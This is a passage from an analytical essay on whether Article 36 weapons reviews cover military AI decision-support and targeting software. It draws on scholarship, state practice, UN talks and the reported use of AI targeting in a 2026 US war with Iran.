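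The legal half of that claim is harder to establish than the technical half. Sixteen interviews can show that engineers adjust models in the field and that users grow accustomed to errors. To show that the law itself has changed, one would also want evidence from courts, military manuals or governments that something once rejected as unreasonable is now accepted. Klonowska does not present the change as wholly for the worse. Her summary says that inaccurate systems can cause misidentification and more civilian deaths, but also that AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can expand what counts as reasonable in a proportionality assessment. If software can predict that destroying a substation will cut power to a hospital, a commander has less excuse for ignoring that effect.

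Her study of dashboards extends the February 2024 argument about what reaches the screen. Suppliers promise a "single pane of glass" that combines many streams of data into one picture of the battlefield. At Task Force 59, she found that this picture relied on many private companies' systems, each depending on others. When an operator sees a vessel marked as suspicious, the mark may be the combined output of several firms' products, so explaining one model would not explain why the vessel was marked. The display also affects what the operator pays attention to.

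Confidence scores attach a number to the system's uncertainty, but Klonowska found that militaries struggle to interpret them and that they often frustrate users. She also found that some forces experiment with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often. If engineers set a threshold of 80 percent and the screen shows only that an object passed, users can't tell a detection at 81 percent from one at 99 percent.

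She cautions against reading such a score as a measure of legal doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about that person's status. The score is a statistical estimate of how likely an image is to show a tank, for example, and it may not reflect how reliable the system is in a new place. It also leaves out anything the model has no data on. If an informant calls to say that a family has moved into the building, a commander can have good reason for doubt even when the score is high.

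Klonowska's answer is "reasonable reliance". Commanders should actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in their situation, and manage its uncertainties as part of their job. This seems to return the burden to the individual whose judgment, by her own account, the software already constrains. According to the same summary, users can hardly contest and verify every output. But a commander can make some of these decisions before the system starts giving recommendations. If tests show that a system identifies targets poorly in rain, the commander can forbid its use in rain, which is easier for an operator than having to spot each error in the few seconds available.

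### What a single review can settle

The thesis implies that a one-time review under the 2022 proposal cannot settle the lawfulness of software that keeps changing. A State could accept all four of the proposal's criteria, review the face-matching program thoroughly, and still know little about its lawfulness a year later, because the review would cover only one version under the conditions of its tests. If engineers later retrained the program on images from another city, its error rate for some group of women could rise without anyone noticing.

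That conclusion is an inference from Klonowska's findings. She comes closest to stating it in her March 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, where she says that every small change to code can have big consequences and that the law "does not have easy answers for" constant change. She was speaking about the law in general and did not mention Article 36, though the thesis bibliography lists a forthcoming article by her on feedback loops, offline learning systems and Article 36 reviews.

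Offline systems, which stop learning when they enter service, may still need more than one review because engineers can retrain them on data from the field and install the new version. That data may contain users' mistakes. In the Asser Institute interview, Klonowska describes a user who is unsure about a recommendation and marks it as flawed. If the recommendation was correct, the user has introduced an error that can spread through the system. Armies can also change what a program does without retraining it. For example, lowering the confidence threshold from 90 to 80 percent puts more people on the list of possible targets.

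An initial review is still worth doing because it can reject a program that has no lawful use and set rules for later changes, such as who may alter a threshold and which tests a new version must pass. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, proposes repeated reviews because both the algorithm and its environment are sources of uncertainty. Lawyers disagree about which changes should trigger a new review, but each review needs fresh test results. Klonowska says updated systems usually cannot be tested adequately. If she is right, an army that retrains its targeting software every week and needs a month to test it must either hold back the updates or use software whose error rate nobody has measured.

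## What States and regulators do with decision-support systems, to December 2026

Few States are publicly known to review their weapons, let alone their software. More than 170 States are party to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan relies on a count of fewer than 20 countries that conduct legal reviews. The count dates from 2019 and includes only countries whose practice is public, so the true figure for 2026 may well be higher. It would have to be more than four times as high for most parties to be complying.

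### Who reviews, and what they include

The low number weakens the argument that Article 36 has become customary law, which would bind States that never joined the Protocol. Supporters point to the Protocol's wide membership and to the precedent of 1868. Buchan argues that most parties probably don't do what the article requires, and that those that do may simply be obeying the treaty, so their reviews are weak evidence of custom. Lawyers therefore give extra weight to what States outside the treaty do. Buchan knows of only two such States that review weapons, the United States and Israel, and neither has accepted a customary duty to do so.

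The ICRC also bases the duty on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which is customary law too and obliges States "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. It argues that a State cannot do so without reviewing its new weapons. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but in his view it does not require one during study and development, and the review need only cover IHL. Both limits matter for targeting software. Engineers choose its labels and training data during development, and those choices may be hard to undo if the review comes just before deployment. Such software may also depend on mass surveillance, and Article 36 would require the reviewer to consider the right to privacy as well as IHL. For parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, that includes the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance.

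States that conduct reviews differ in what they include. The table draws on the national documents that Buchan cites and, for Australia's older instruction, on Lawand's collection. The last column is an inference from the documents' wording, not an official answer.

| State | What its published policy includes | A separate program that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons and weapon systems, as policy. A 1979 Army regulation counts only components that directly injure or damage. | Outside the review |
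| Israel | New weapons, with no acknowledged duty under Article 36 | Unclear |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | Weapon systems and their integral parts, and the structural use of weapons or means | Open, since in 2017 they left "means" undecided |
| Australia | Weapons, means and methods. A 2005 instruction listed targeting devices as weapons. | Probably inside |
| United Kingdom | Weapons, including equipment already in service elsewhere, and again after any change in "use or capability" | Unclear |

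In its wording, the United States comes closest to denying that such software needs a review. Because the US government regards reviews as policy, it can also change which systems need one at any time.

There are better reasons to read Article 36 narrowly than the word "weapon". Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for SIPRI, point out that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching it on, and the weapon then acts on that assessment. A decision-support system only informs an assessment that a person still has to make. They call it "less clear" that Article 36 covers such systems, and say that States and experts have yet to address the question systematically. A government could add that the person who approves an attack must already do everything feasible to verify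 the target, so the law controls the software through its user. That argument holds only if the user has the time and information to check what the software recommends.

The ICRC reads the article more broadly. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that decision-support systems built into weapon platforms are means of warfare, that those influencing how forces use weapons are methods of warfare, and that both need a review.

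### Buchan's shorter route

Buchan reaches much the same result as Klonowska with one question instead of four criteria. He starts from McClelland's "direct impact" definition of means and asks whether a system informs targeting by helping people identify enemy forces and structures. Gospel and Lavender do, and so does Where's Daddy?, a system Israel reportedly used to track people to their homes, where strikes were more likely to succeed than in tunnels or bunkers. Buchan calls all three means of warfare even though people make the final decisions. His test excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate.

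He doesn't explain why the impact is still "direct" when analysts, intelligence officers and attack planners all come between Lavender's output and a bombing. Klonowska's account of co-production could supply the reason.

Buchan's question is more practical than Klonowska's legality criterion, because a project manager can answer it without predicting a violation. But it is narrower than the definition he starts from. McClelland's mine-clearance vehicle, for example, does not identify an enemy. The Palantir platform that Ukraine reportedly uses to plan mine clearance could have a similar effect on offensive capability, yet the answer to Buchan's question would be no unless the platform also helped to find targets. The exclusion of mapping also needs care. A map that shows only slopes and rivers is plainly different from Gospel, but if it also records what each building is used for, it can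 determine which buildings a force attacks.

Buchan also describes what a review of Where's Daddy? should contain. Striking people at home puts relatives and neighbours at risk, and the harm is more likely to be excessive when the target is a low-ranking fighter. He says the reviewer should warn commanders of this, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. A reviewer who examined only the bomb would have had no reason to think about family homes. Still, these conditions mostly restate the rules on proportionality and precaution, which already bind commanders. A reviewer could have gone further and forbidden the system's use against low-ranking fighters.

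### When a retrained model needs another review

Australia is among the States that want reviews to continue after a system enters service, and its 2024 guide provides for this for autonomous weapons. The scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders agree. Buchan's test of material change fits the text better, because Article 36 applies to what is "new" and a duty of constant review would make that word almost redundant. The main difficulty with the test is deciding which changes to a model are material.

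An update that lets the face-matching program run on cheaper hardware would need no new review, like the lighter drone in Buchan's example. Adding suspected couriers to the people it may recommend would clearly need one. But suppose engineers retrain the program on images from another city, and the share of uninvolved women it wrongly matches rises from one in a hundred to three in a hundred. If it examines 2,000 such women in a week, it will recommend about sixty of them instead of twenty. Its function is the same but its error rate has risen, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the change is material, and nobody would raise the question without testing the new version.

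Buchan's approach therefore still requires testing after every update, even if a lawyer sees only some of the results. If the Australian approach were extended to decision support, a reviewer would receive the results throughout. An army could combine the two: the first review would set a limit, say two wrong matches in a hundred, and any version that exceeded it would go back to the lawyers. Users would need to know about such limits. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites wanted users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which a system had passed review, partly so that they could tell when it needed another.

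Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to review, and Buchan accepts that they may develop unlawful behaviour after passing their tests. He suggests that reviewers confine them to defence or to predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. Requiring human control adds little for decision support, where a person already approves each recommendation. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their legal advisers can review complex AI on the battlefield, because they may lack the technical knowledge and have no experts to consult. They may therefore be unable to review the changes when engineers retrain models at the front, as Klonowska's thesis describes.

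### Talks on military AI

The oldest international talks still deal only with autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the UN expert group adopted a report that was heavily watered down, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International. In November a conference of the Convention's parties extended the talks for two years. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both phrases were gone from the draft by half past three on the last night.

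The General Assembly addresses autonomous weapons separately and can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that IHL and human rights law apply to these systems, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 163 States in support of a resolution on the subject. Such resolutions do not bind States, and these concern weapons rather than decision-support systems.

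Decision support fits more easily into the Assembly's newer work on military AI in general. In December 2025 the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against, and Iran abstained. The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The resolution, as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, asks only for a "written factual summary" for the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, sees the possible beginnings of a permanent forum but expects the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

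Individual States had started two broader initiatives outside the UN. The United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in November 2023, and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produced a "Blueprint for action" in September 2024. Both are broad enough to cover decision-support systems, but neither is legally binding. Buchan adds that Article 36 requires a review against the law, not against principles of responsible use. A State that endorsed every such principle could therefore still owe a separate legal review, and it could conduct that review properly without considering the principles.

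When Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision support, and they set out three ways to respond. First, States could add the subject to the talks on autonomous weapons, where they have discussed for a decade how people interact with automated targeting. But those talks focus on the use of force and avoid singling out AI, so they might leave out much of what is distinctive about decision support. Second, States could start a new process, which could cover more but would take time and money and might produce contradictory rules. Third, they could deal with decision support as one part of military AI. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice depends on political will.

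The November result makes the first option less attractive, because that option would give Russia and the United States a veto over rules on decision support as well. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but it can only make recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that the two kinds of system can merge in practice. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software directly to fire control, and an operator who passively approves every recommendation is in effect using an autonomous weapon. A future treaty might therefore cover some of this software, depending on how armies used it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

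### The 2026 war with Iran

In the war with Iran, the United States used targeting software of a kind that its review policy appears not to cover. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US government credits AI decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the early pace did not last. Large language models helped identify and prioritize targets. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Pentagon's main platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, incorporates xAI's Grok and reportedly Anthropic's Claude. Reports credit Grok with 2,000 of the approximately 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours.

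On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. The press reports and documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey cite point to an outdated entry in the military's target database, though much of the public debate was about whether an AI system had mistaken the school for a military target. Analysts had reportedly questioned the school's classification years earlier, but nobody corrected it. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in the documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that many records had gone years without review and the leadership accepted this. The Pentagon had issued no official statement on the strike by mid-July, so this explanation rests on journalism and one former insider's testimony.

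Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI shortened the time between the bad record and the attack, and left people fewer chances to catch the error. Their argument is plausible because AI systems reportedly played some part in the operation. But the public evidence they describe does not show how the school got onto the strike list or how long anyone examined it, and the same record could have misled a planner working without AI.

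A legal review of the language models alone would probably have missed the fault. A model that summarizes its records accurately does well in a test of accuracy, but it will also repeat a record that wrongly lists a school as a military site. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to examine the whole targeting process, including the database. Shoker and Dorsey want armies to test systems this way before deployment, including the operators, the command structure and the tempo. They add that AI companies' own safety tests do not cover military decision support.

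A reviewer who took that approach could have asked what share of the records met the revalidation rule. If the former analyst is right, the answer would have been alarming, and the reviewer could have required the software to display each record's age and to withhold any record older than five years until someone checked it against a recent image. The reviewer could also have compared the planned pace with the available staff. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets a day takes 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would require 1,500 analysts if sustained for 24 hours.

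The Pentagon had meanwhile cut staff who might have helped with such a review. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The same report credits the centre with an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That figure does not show whether the faster check finds as many schools.

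The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so no treaty obliged it to conduct this review, though on Buchan's reading of the Geneva Conventions it should have reviewed the system before fielding it. A review might have changed little. According to the former analyst, managers knew the records were out of date and kept using them. A reviewer in the same department could have stopped them only with the authority to withhold approval.
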